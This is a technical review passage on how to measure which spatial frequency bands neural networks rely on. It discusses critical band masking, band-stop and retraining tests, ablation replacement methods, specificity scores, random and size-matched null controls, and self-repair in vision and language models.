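Gavrikov and Keuper object that each condition has only about 30 random images and that the test works poorly for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them. With 30 images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so a network can cross the threshold at the wrong noise level by chance. Shifting just one of the seven scores changes the fitted width.

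The low contrast causes the second problem, because strongly adversarially trained networks do badly on faint images. Some score below 50% before the experimenter adds any noise, so every band counts as critical. Subramanian and colleagues excluded 12 of the 88 available networks for this reason, including three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They suggest dividing each accuracy by the network's accuracy without noise, which gave very similar channels in the networks they tried. They left this out of their main analysis because it sets a different threshold for each network.

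Gavrikov and Keuper adopted a similar correction, scored answers against all 1,000 classes and used all 50,000 validation images in every condition, which reduces the standard error to about 0.2 percentage points. They also ran the 16-category test on their 48 networks and found no correlation between its results and those of their own version. This disagreement shows that a channel width has little meaning apart from the procedure used to measure it. Because they changed the number of images, the number of classes and the threshold together, we can't tell which change mattered.

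Different measures can also disagree. Across the 48 networks, the channel's centre frequency had no significant correlation with accuracy on low-pass images and a weak negative correlation (−0.29) with accuracy on high-pass images. If centre frequency and accuracy on filtered images measured the same kind of reliance, networks with higher centres should have done better on the high-pass images. A claim about reliance therefore has to include how it was measured, and agreement between two measures with different confounds is much better evidence than a precise result from one.

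### Removing bands and retraining without them

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, which makes it a coarse score for band-stop images. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, instead compared the model's full output probabilities before and after removing a band, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

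Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for the intact and filtered images. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. It detects shifts too small to change an answer, but it doesn't measure whether the answers got worse. If a two-class model's confidence in the same answer falls from 99% to 60%, the divergence is 0.14. If its probabilities move from 55–45 to 45–55, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.005. Reporting accuracy alongside the divergence shows whether the answers got worse.

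Oh and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to find tumours in prostate tissue, one set on colour images of stained tissue and the other on ten-channel infrared images of the same tissue. They removed each of seven octave bands in turn. In the stained-tissue networks, 51% of the total response came from frequencies above 56 cpi, which in these images are patterns that repeat about every 18 micrometres or less. In the infrared networks, more than 70% came from frequencies below 3.5 cpi.

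They checked this result by retraining the networks on images with progressively less spatial detail. When they reduced each image to a single average colour or spectrum, the stained-tissue networks lost more than 20 points of accuracy, while the infrared networks lost less than half a point. The infrared network trained on full images and the one trained on averages gave the same answer for 84% of the test images. This makes it unlikely that the low-frequency preference was an artefact of testing networks on filtered images they had not been trained on.

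Oh and colleagues translated the infrared images into artificial stained-tissue images. Networks trained on the translations reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for networks trained directly on the infrared images, so the infrared images contained useful detail that the second group had failed to learn from. A trained model can therefore rely little on a frequency band even when that band is informative.

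Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, make the same distinction with two experiments on images of textiles, terrain, tissue and other subjects in which texture matters more than outline. In the first, they kept the trained network fixed, removed one narrow frequency component at a time from the test images, and measured each component's contribution by the loss of accuracy. Most of the contribution came from a few of the lowest frequencies. In the second, they trained new networks with low frequencies removed from both the training and test images, and accuracy rose by up to 10%. The original networks had therefore relied on low frequencies even though higher ones could support better decisions.

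Their components come from the cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform in which component $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the image. The textile networks did best without the lowest 17 groups of components, which extend to about 8 cpi. The lowest group contains only the image's mean brightness in each colour channel, so a loss of accuracy after removing it reflects a shift in brightness or colour and doesn't show whether the network uses coarse structure.

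The width of the removed band also affects the result. Şirin and colleagues found that networks trained on tissue images relied mainly on low frequencies, whereas Oh and colleagues found that their stained-tissue networks relied most on frequencies above 56 cpi. The two studies differed in method as well as in data and tasks. The octave from 56 to 112 cpi contains more than a hundred of the narrow groups, while the lowest octaves contain only a few each. When one high-frequency group is removed, its neighbours still carry nearly the same information, so removing one group at a time will understate reliance on high frequencies. Testing a claim about an octave therefore requires removing the whole octave.

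### A correlation that failed under intervention

Adversarial spectra gave the clearest example of a frequency band that correlates with a behaviour without causing it. Shao and colleagues studied ResNet-18 networks trained to classify photographs while matching activity recorded from one of seven regions of the human visual system. Matching later regions made the networks more robust to adversarial attack. One explanation was that matching brain activity shifts a network towards the frequencies people use.

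Shao and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on the networks, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and measured the share of their power in each octave. Across the seven aligned networks and three controls, the share between 28 and 56 cycles per image (cpi) had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cpi and −0.81 for the share from 56 to 112 cpi.

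The ten data points are less independent than they look. Robustness rises with the position of the brain region in the visual hierarchy, so any property that rises in the same order will correlate strongly with it. The shares also add up to 100%, so a drop in the top octave forces a rise elsewhere. Even white noise would have a large share in a high octave. If the experimenter sums power around each ring, a white-noise perturbation would have about 75% of its power between 56 and 112 cpi, because that ring contains the most waves. Averaging around the ring instead would give 50%. Shao and colleagues describe the step both ways. The choice matters little for comparing networks, but it matters for claiming that a single network depends mainly on high frequencies.

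They then tested the explanation directly by training new networks with 30% or 50% of the photographs phase-scrambled at all frequencies except 28 to 56 cpi. The adversarial spectra confirmed that these networks relied more on that band. Their robustness fell, and it fell further with the larger share of scrambled images. Preserving the lowest frequencies instead improved robustness modestly at most, even though it shifted reliance much more than brain alignment had. Networks trained to rely more on both bands were also less robust than the baseline.

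Relying on 28 to 56 cpi is therefore not enough to make a network robust, at least when that reliance comes from training on scrambled images. Shao and colleagues also did the reverse, scrambling only the 28 to 56 cpi band during training. Robustness fell, but less than when they scrambled only frequencies below 3.5 cpi, so the band is not uniquely necessary either. They propose that a frequency bias determines which frequencies a network uses but not which features it extracts from them. Unlike the brain-aligned networks, the networks trained towards these bands gained little or no similarity to human brain activity.

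A claim about a pathway can fail in the same way. A unit's response to 56 cpi may correlate with accuracy across networks or training runs because some other change in the network affects both. Even a successful intervention on a band shows only that the model uses something in that band. Two networks can rely equally on 28 to 56 cpi while one uses the outline of an animal and the other uses the texture of its fur.

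### Blurring that makes errors more human

Removing a band can also change which mistakes a model makes. Wolff and colleagues tested this on a large version of CLIP without retraining it. Shrinking the test images to 64 pixels had already brought the model's errors closer to people's, but blurring the images by 2.5 pixels worked better. It raised agreement with human errors from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between one person and another. Accuracy on the benchmark's distorted images fell from 0.78 to 0.72, which matches the human average.

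That match in accuracy is a confound. Two observers with very different error rates can't make all their mistakes on the same images, so bringing a model's accuracy closer to people's raises the maximum possible agreement between them. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this and found that many models agreed best with people when the models' accuracy matched people's. To test whether high frequencies matter specifically, an experimenter could lower the model's accuracy to 0.72 by weakening a different band and compare the agreement.

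Wolff and colleagues offer partial evidence of another kind. They optimised a filter to maximise agreement, allowing it to keep or suppress any frequency. The resulting filter was again mostly low-pass and scored 0.38. This score may be slightly inflated because they optimised the filter on all the benchmark images, leaving none for testing.

This result is hard to reconcile with the human channel found by critical band masking. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of 2.5 pixels halves the amplitude at 17 cpi and leaves only 2% at 39.6 cpi, the centre of that channel. The filter that made the model's errors more human-like therefore removed nearly all of the frequencies people had seemed to depend on. Viewing time may explain some of the difference. The benchmark showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, whereas Subramanian and colleagues allowed unlimited time. Wolff and colleagues argue that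 the blur approximates the eye's reduced sensitivity to fine detail in brief displays. The measures also differ. Critical band masking tests which noise disrupts people, while the benchmark comparison tests which images a model must be given to make the same mistakes as people.

### Tuned filters with little influence on the output

The spatial frequencies that a network's units are tuned to can differ from those its decisions depend on. In *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, Deza and Konkle (2020) trained networks to sort photographs into 20 kinds of scene, after altering the photographs in ways that imitate human vision. In one condition, the centre of each photograph stayed sharp and the blur increased towards the edges, just as human vision is sharpest where the eye is pointing. They trained ten AlexNets and ten ResNet-18s on these images.

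The first layers of these networks contained both low- and high-frequency filters, including fine striped ones like those in networks trained on sharp photographs. Yet these networks classified low-pass images well and high-pass images poorly, while networks trained on sharp photographs did much better on the high-pass images. Deza and Konkle infer that later layers reduce the influence of the fine filters. An experimenter who tested the first layer with gratings would have found units tuned to high frequencies and might have wrongly concluded that the networks' decisions depended on them.

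The evidence has two gaps. Deza and Konkle judged the filters from pictures of their weights and did not measure tuning curves. They also appear to have applied the high-pass filter after the blur, which would leave the outer parts of the image nearly blank. Poor accuracy could then reflect how little of the scene remained visible, even if the network used fine detail at the centre. A band-stop test would avoid this problem by removing high frequencies only from the sharp centre and recording how the network's answers change. If the answers barely changed while the fine filters' activations fell sharply, the network would have units tuned to a band that has little effect on its output.

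## Ablating a candidate pathway

Ablation can show whether fine filters like those in Deza and Konkle's networks influence the output. If the filters carry fine detail that the network uses, ablating them should reduce performance on high-band images and have little effect on low-band ones. However, a poorly chosen replacement value can itself reduce performance on every band, and a poorly chosen metric can make equal damage across bands look selective.

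### Procedure

1. Choose the pathway on one set of photographs, using its tuning, its weights or its responses to filtered images.
2. Fix the replacement value without using the test photographs.
3. Filter held-out photographs to each band, equalise their contrast, and record the network's performance with and without the ablation.
4. Repeat step 3 with several matched controls (random sets of similar components).
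5. Compare the candidate's result with the spread of the controls' results.

The test photographs must differ from those used to select the units, because selection exaggerates effects. If an experimenter picks the ten units out of 1,000 that respond most selectively to high frequencies, some will be chosen because of quirks in the photographs used and will be less selective on other photographs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used 1,000 examples of a task to find each circuit in a language model and 200 others to measure the effect of ablating it.

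### Replacement values

Write $a(x)$ for the pathway's activation on image $x$. The table gives the four common replacements.

| Method | Replacement | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | A value that may never occur in normal use |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X)]$, the average over a reference set | The usual level, with no information about the image |
| Resampled | $a(x')$, from a random other image | A realistic activation that describes the wrong image |
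| Optimised | $a^*$, the constant that disturbs the output least | Whatever fixed value the rest of the network tolerates best |

A pathway's usual output is rarely zero, so zero is rarely a neutral replacement for it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, whereas zero ablation removes both. Later layers learned their weights with the average present, so removing it can disrupt them even if the varying part is irrelevant to the task.

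Setting a pathway's output to zero could mislead a frequency experiment. Suppose the output $a$ averages 6 and varies only with fine detail. A later unit adds it to a coarse signal $b$, which ranges from 1 to 4, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 7)$. With $a$ fixed at its mean, the unit outputs $b - 1$, so the coarse signal gets through. With $a$ set to zero, the sum is always negative and the unit outputs zero. Zeroing the pathway therefore blocks the coarse signal too, so the pathway appears to process both coarse and fine detail when it carries only fine detail.

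*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind for registers, which are extra vectors that some vision transformers process alongside the image patches. In a small version of DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, zeroing the four registers after every block cut the accuracy of a linear classifier from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0 or 62.1%. By the last layer, zeroing had also changed the attention patterns far more than mean replacement had, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.18 compared with 0.001.

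To check that mean replacement is strong enough to reveal an effect, Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, with its average. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, so the method can detect the loss of image-specific information. The DINOv3 registers are a weaker test than they seem, because replacing them barely changed the patch features (cosine similarity 0.998 or higher). In DINOv2 with registers, replacing them lowered the similarity to about 0.95, and accuracy still stayed within a percentage point.

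*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads in preliminary experiments. The researchers interpret a large effect only as evidence that the model needs something the head supplies, which may include its average. However, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. The average is also irrelevant to a claim about spatial frequency, because it's the same whatever the image contains.

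The result of mean ablation depends on the images used to compute the mean. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. On 384-pixel images, mean ablation of a block did 0.23 percentage points more damage, on average, than a random perturbation of the same size. The difference vanished when they reused means from 224-pixel images. Using the mean from ordinary photographs could cause a similar problem in tests on filtered images. A high-frequency pathway is barely active on an image with only low frequencies, so setting its activity to that mean would add a false signal of fine detail.

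The reference set should therefore contain equal numbers of filtered images from all the bands. Using a separate average for each band would avoid the false signal, but the replacement would give later layers information about which band was present. Reporting results from both versions shows whether the choice of average affects them.

Resampling keeps each activation realistic but inserts information from another image. It also changes the activation more than mean ablation does. If the two images are independent, the difference between their activations has twice the variance of one activation's deviation from the mean, so the change is about $\sqrt2$ times as large. Kousar and Zia found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of twelve blocks and significantly less in none.

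Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, either because the model treats the image as a different one or because the new value conflicts with its other activations. To minimise spoofing, they choose the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

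where $M(X)$ is the full model's output, $M(X,a)$ its output with the pathway fixed at $a$, and $L$ the loss between them. On the distribution used to choose $a^*$, no replacement that ignores the image can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling averages the damage over many constants, none of which can beat the best one. Any extra damage from these methods must be spoofing, since $a^*$ removes just as much information.

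Li and Janson compared the methods on heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for frequency bands in a vision model. For optimal ablation, the experimenter starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent on images from all the bands together. Fitting it only to ordinary photographs would guarantee the least damage on those photographs, but not on filtered images.

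Another option is to patch in the pathway's activation from a copy of the image without the high band. Li and Janson call this *counterfactual* ablation and count it as partial, because the replacement still depends on the image. That dependence is useful here because the pathway keeps its response to everything except the band under test. Among methods whose replacement does not depend on the image, optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zeroing.

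### A specificity score

A network's logits are the raw scores it gives to the possible classes. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the others, so it is positive when the answer is right. Let $m_H$ and $m_L$ be the average margins on high-band and low-band images before the ablation, and $m_H'$ and $m_L'$ the averages afterwards. The specificity score is a difference of differences:

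$$S = (m_H - m_H') - (m_L - m_L').$$

A positive score means that the ablation does more harm in the high band. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ablated components | High-band margin | Low-band margin | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pathway | 4.0 → 1.0 (drop of 3.0) | 3.8 → 3.5 (drop of 0.3) | 2.7 |
| Matched control | 4.0 → 3.7 (drop of 0.3) | 3.8 → 3.6 (drop of 0.2) | 0.1 |

With more than two bands, the experimenter can subtract the average drop in the other bands from the drop in the target band. Neighbouring bands will usually show some drop too, because tuning curves overlap and so do filter masks.

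The same formula works poorly with accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an image's margin crosses zero. Suppose that margins in each band follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and that ablating a general-purpose pathway lowers every margin by 1. If the low-band average falls from 4 to 3, accuracy drops from 97.7% to 93.3%. If the high-band images are harder and their average falls from 1 to 0, accuracy drops from 69.1% to 50.0%. The accuracy-based score would be almost 15 percentage points in favour of high-frequency specificity, even though the ablation lowers margins equally in both bands and the margin-based score is zero.

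When accuracy is near the floor, the bias reverses. A band with an average margin of −4 starts at 2.3% accuracy, so ablation can lower it by at most 2.3 percentage points. This is a real risk for high-band images, on which the best of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks kept only 9% of its normal accuracy. Li and Subramani similarly found ablation results hard to interpret for a language model whose accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

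If the model's margin on high-band images is too close to the floor to show a drop, the experimenter can use ordinary photographs and copies with the high band removed. Ablating a high-frequency pathway should reduce the margin on the intact photographs but barely change it on the copies, which lack the frequencies the pathway carries.

An ablation that halves every logit also halves every margin, even though the ranking of the classes stays the same. In the invented example, this would give $S = 0.1$ because the two bands start with similar margins, but starting margins of 8 and 2 would give $S = 3$. Choosing photographs for which the intact network has similar margins in both bands reduces this effect.

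The rank of the correct class is another check, because rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Kousar and Zia recommend reporting it alongside accuracy and probability. Ablating one MambaVision block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class, so the network had become more confident.

### Removing tuned filters from AlexNet

*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few published experiments that ablate units according to their frequency tuning. The primate visual system has one group of cells that responds best to coarse patterns and only weakly to colour, and another that responds best to fine detail and colour. Newborns see blurry images with little colour, and the study tested whether a network trained first on similar images would develop a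 similar division.

The networks were versions of AlexNet with 48 first-layer filters, each 22 pixels wide. One group trained for 200 passes through ImageNet in sharp colour. The other group, called biomimetic, trained for 100 passes on blurred greyscale images and then 100 on sharp colour ones. Each group had five networks, which started from different random weights.

To measure each filter's frequency tuning, they took the Fourier transform of its weights, averaged the amplitude $A(f)$ over orientation, and computed

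$$\bar f = \frac{\sum_f A(f)\, f}{\sum_f A(f)}.$$

Their colour score measures how much the red, green and blue weights differ in the filter's most colourful pixels. They then removed filters in order of either score and tested the network on 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network has a shape bias if it names the shape (cat) more often than the texture (elephant).

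The biomimetic networks had a much stronger shape bias than the standard ones. Removing fewer than 12 of their 48 filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive, abolished it. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. When Vogelsang and colleagues ranked the filters by frequency, removing the low-frequency ones produced similar but slightly weaker results. In the standard networks, the order of removal mattered less.

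These results don't isolate frequency, because many filters in the biomimetic networks are both coarse and nearly colourless. The two rankings therefore remove many of the same filters. Ranking filters by colour had a slightly stronger effect, so frequency might matter only because it correlates with colour. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing coarse and fine filters with similar colour scores, though 48 filters allow few such pairs. The standard networks are also an imperfect comparison, because some of their colourless filters prefer high frequencies. Removing their least colourful filters doesn't remove the same frequencies as it does in the biomimetic networks.

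Removing the coarse or colourless filters from the biomimetic networks also harmed ordinary classification more than removing the fine or colourful ones, which is another complication. As a network approaches random guessing, its rates of shape and texture answers both approach one in sixteen, so any bias disappears. A specificity score would compare the loss of shape answers with the loss of texture answers.

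Removing filters from the opposite end of the ranking controls for the number of filters removed, but not for the strength of their signals. Photographs usually vary more in brightness than in colour and have more amplitude at low frequencies, so the coarse, colourless filters probably have the largest activations. Vogelsang and colleagues do not report removing random sets of filters matched for activation size. They also ran no formal statistical tests, although the pattern recurred across the five runs and in networks with different filter sizes and training schedules.

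### Refitting and other uses of the word "ablation"

*Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024) removes whole frequency channels from a model and then retrains what is left. The model has four fixed sets of striped filters, which imitate the primary visual cortex, and a linear classifier that distinguishes faces from other objects. On its 340-pixel images, the four channels are centred at about 1.3, 2.7, 5.3 and 10.6 cycles per image.

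With moderate changes in size and orientation and a blurred scene behind each object, the full model was correct 82% of the time. Removing any one channel and refitting the classifier made little difference. Removing two also had a small effect, unless they were the two highest-frequency channels. Either of those two alone did about as well as the full model, while either of the two lowest alone did clearly worse. Quaia and Krauzlis acknowledge that the higher channels may do better because they have more filters, which give the classifier more measurements to work with. From lowest to highest frequency, the channels contain 144, 144, 1,024 and 5,776 filters.

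Ablating a channel without refitting the classifier tests whether the trained model uses that channel. If the classifier is refitted after the ablation, the experiment instead tests whether the remaining channels contain enough information for the task. Suppose two channels carry the same signal and the trained classifier uses only the first. Removing the first channel reduces performance to chance, which correctly shows that the classifier relied on it. Refitting the classifier then moves the weight to the second channel, and performance recovers.

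Quaia and Krauzlis's result therefore shows that the channels carry overlapping information about faces. In a second experiment that supports this, they removed the 1,686 filters whose classifier weights had kept the same sign in at least 90 of 100 training runs, and performance fell only slightly. Neither result shows how much the original classifier depended on any channel. An experimenter with a candidate pathway in a trained network should keep all the other weights fixed, including the final classifier's.

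"Ablation" can also mean changing the frequency content. Abraham, Hauenstein and Scheirer (2025), in *Wavelet-Based Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Transformers via Frequency-Aware Ablations*, removed wavelet subbands, which separate coarse structure from detail at successive scales, and looked for changes in a vision transformer's representations and attention. High-frequency subbands appeared to affect both, though Abraham and colleagues call the findings preliminary and tested only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Like a test with band-stop images, this method shows how the transformer responds when a band is missing, but it can't identify a pathway because all the heads and units remain in place.

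### Comparing with random components

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used random controls to test attention heads that appear to follow continuous contours. They measured how much more each head attended to a neighbouring patch when a curve continued smoothly into it than when they rotated the patch and broke the curve. They then mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads in the layers before a given point, and measured the effect with a probe that predicts from two patches' activations whether the patches belong to the same object.

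Their selectivity measure, which has the same form as $S$, is the probe's loss of accuracy on intact shapes minus its loss on shapes with rotated or shuffled patches. For each layer of seven vision transformers, they also ablated 20 random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the continuity heads. The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer per model.

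That criterion is lenient. Tartaglini and Lepori show the controls as an interquartile range, and a random set has a 25% chance of scoring above its upper end. If a model had 12 independent layers, the chance of this happening in at least one of them would be $1 - 0.75^{12}$, or 97%. The ablated sets overlap, so the layers aren't independent and the true chance is lower, but still considerable. But some of the random sets probably included continuity heads, which would make a real difference look smaller. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but somewhat preliminary.

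Experimenters can avoid the problem in a frequency experiment by fixing the layer in advance. With 20 control sets, a candidate that beats them all has a one-sided $p$-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If they try 12 layers and report the best, 20 sets are too few.

If ablating a circuit does more harm than ablating random components, that doesn't show the circuit is specific, because it may consist of components that the model needs for everything. In Li and Subramani's experiments on five language models, ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks usually did more harm than ablating random components of the same number and type. But on average, it harmed that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific.

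The control for a high-frequency pathway is a low-frequency pathway chosen by the same method. If each pathway processes the frequencies attributed to it, ablating the first should give a positive $S$ and ablating the second a negative one. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* provides an example with object categories. The researchers used one set of images to find units that prefer categories such as faces, then silenced those units. Recognition suffered most for the categories that activated the silenced units most strongly ($r = -0.61$ for face units). Silencing the face units in the first five layers also reduced the response to faces in the sixth, which links the units into a pathway.

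### Comparing with perturbations of the same size

Ablating random components doesn't rule out the possibility that any disturbance at the candidate's location would do the same damage. Kousar and Zia tested this with what they call a *size-matched null*. Mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar a - a(x)$ to a block's output $a(x)$, where $\bar a$ is the block's average output. The null adds the same $\Delta$ with its channels shuffled, so it has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the null, the extra damage depends on the content of the block's output.

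In the smallest version of MambaVision, ablating block L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block did. On 50,000 images, this drop was far beyond chance, but the shuffled version of the ablation lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the average difference between real and shuffled damage was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). The size of the drops seems to reflect mainly where the network is fragile, although a standard analysis would call L2B4 the most important block.

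The test does detect an effect of content in other networks, so the MambaVision result doesn't mean that ablation always measures fragility. In the vision transformer DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls, and in the transformer Swin-T up to 1.0 point more. Part of the difference arises because ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage, only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to total damage, the effect of content was 0.20 in MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

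Shuffling can also be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia checked for this with a second null, which reverses the sign of randomly chosen channels but keeps every value's magnitude in its original channel. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same results as shuffling. They also averaged over ten shuffles, because a single shuffle can be misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

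Size-matched nulls are especially important for a frequency claim, because ablating a tuned pathway changes its activation by different amounts in different bands. Suppose a pathway's activation is 5 on images from one octave and 1 on images from each of six others. Its average is about 1.6, so mean ablation changes it by 3.4 in the preferred octave and 0.6 elsewhere. Even a meaningless disturbance of those sizes would probably do more damage in the preferred octave and produce a positive $S$. In the invented example, if shuffled disturbances scored 1.2, only 1.5 of the candidate's score of 2.7 would depend on what the pathway computes.

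The experimenter should also ablate the whole pathway at once. Removing all six attention blocks from MambaVision reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances in all six reduced it by 4.2 points when each block had its own shuffle, and by 7.8 when blocks in the same stage shared one, which keeps their disturbances aligned. The blocks therefore jointly carry information that single ablations barely reveal, perhaps because the remaining blocks compensate. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, aligned shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage. The experimenter should run the same control before treating a large joint effect as evidence that two units belong to one pathway.

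## Redundant pathways and circuits that only look specialised

Ablation can miss a pathway that the model uses if another route carries the same signal. Experimenters may also wrongly conclude that the model processes frequency bands separately if they search for the circuit behind each band and find different sets of connections that all compute the same thing.

### An attention head whose removal changed few labels

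Chest X-rays often have text, such as a hospital code, stamped in a corner. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a standard vision transformer for heads that attend to this text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, head 10 in layer 8 gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the lungs. When they painted over the corner with matching tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77.

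They then ablated this head in a classifier trained to diagnose X-rays, and only 10 of the 200 labels (5%) changed. Ablating two more heads along with it changed 10% of the labels. In a second classifier, ablating the first head alone changed one label. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal, so the remaining ones make up for any that are removed.

Their results would also be expected if the classifiers ignored the text. With three heads ablated, labels changed in 9.8% of the images where the head attended to the corner and in 11.7% of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi identified the head in a general-purpose model but ablated it in classifiers that other people had trained, and they don't report whether it still attended to text there. It may have, since it still did so in 121 of the 123 images after they fine-tuned the general-purpose model themselves. They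 chose the other two heads because their attention was narrowly focused, and don't report how often those heads attend to text. The sample is also small. For the single head, a 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from roughly −7 to +6 percentage points.

The experiment does not test whether the classifier relies on the text, which could be done by painting over the text and checking whether the labels change. If they changed, but ablating the head did not change them, some other route would have to be carrying information about the text. If painting over the text did not change the labels either, the null result from ablation would not be evidence of redundancy.

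### Self-repair

Redundancy is better documented in language models than in vision models. When researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components often change in ways that restore part of the output, an effect called self-repair. In the standard example, GPT-2 small is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output.

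In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating all three name movers reduced the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To confirm that the backups were responsible for the recovery, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin then fell by a further 0.57.

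Some self-repair comes from normalisation, which can magnify the remaining contributions to the residual stream after a large one is removed. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation scale at its values from the intact model, the backups still kept about 80% of their gain in importance.

Kousar and Zia treat the large effect of ablating MambaVision's attention blocks together as a vision analogue of self-repair. They also point out that networks with a residual stream behave like collections of shallower paths, so removing one block usually does little harm.

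### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is not necessarily a reaction to damage. One component may oppose another all the time, in which case ablating the second removes the signal that the first was opposing.

Their argument rests on a common scale for ablations. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on one input and $a(x')$ its activation on a partner that differs in a single respect. The midpoint is $m = \tfrac12[a(x)+a(x')]$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x')-a(x)$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

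$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component keeps its own activation, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's activation. At $\lambda = 0$ its activation is the midpoint of the two and carries no information about which of the two inputs the model received.

Suppose a pathway's activation is 5 on a photograph and 1 on a copy without the high band, and dose is measured on a scale where 1 is the photograph's activation and −1 is the copy's. Setting the pathway to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which is a larger change than removing the band. On a second photograph, where the two activations are 3.5 and 2.5, zero gives a dose of −6. Replacing the activation with an average of 3.2 instead gives doses of 0.1 and 0.4. Zeroing the pathway is therefore a much stronger intervention on some photographs than on others, and the experimenter can't control the difference.

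Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on true and false statements that differed only in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's dose and measured how much each of 81 later units or directions contributed to the correct verdict. They modelled the contribution of unit $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

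where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution that does not depend on the core. A unit with a positive $\gamma_r$ relays the core's signal. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, so its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

A unit that responds linearly to the core would produce this straight line. A backup that switches on only after serious damage would produce a flat line followed by a rise. The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 units (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

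Those test doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit the results equally well, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the high proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units.

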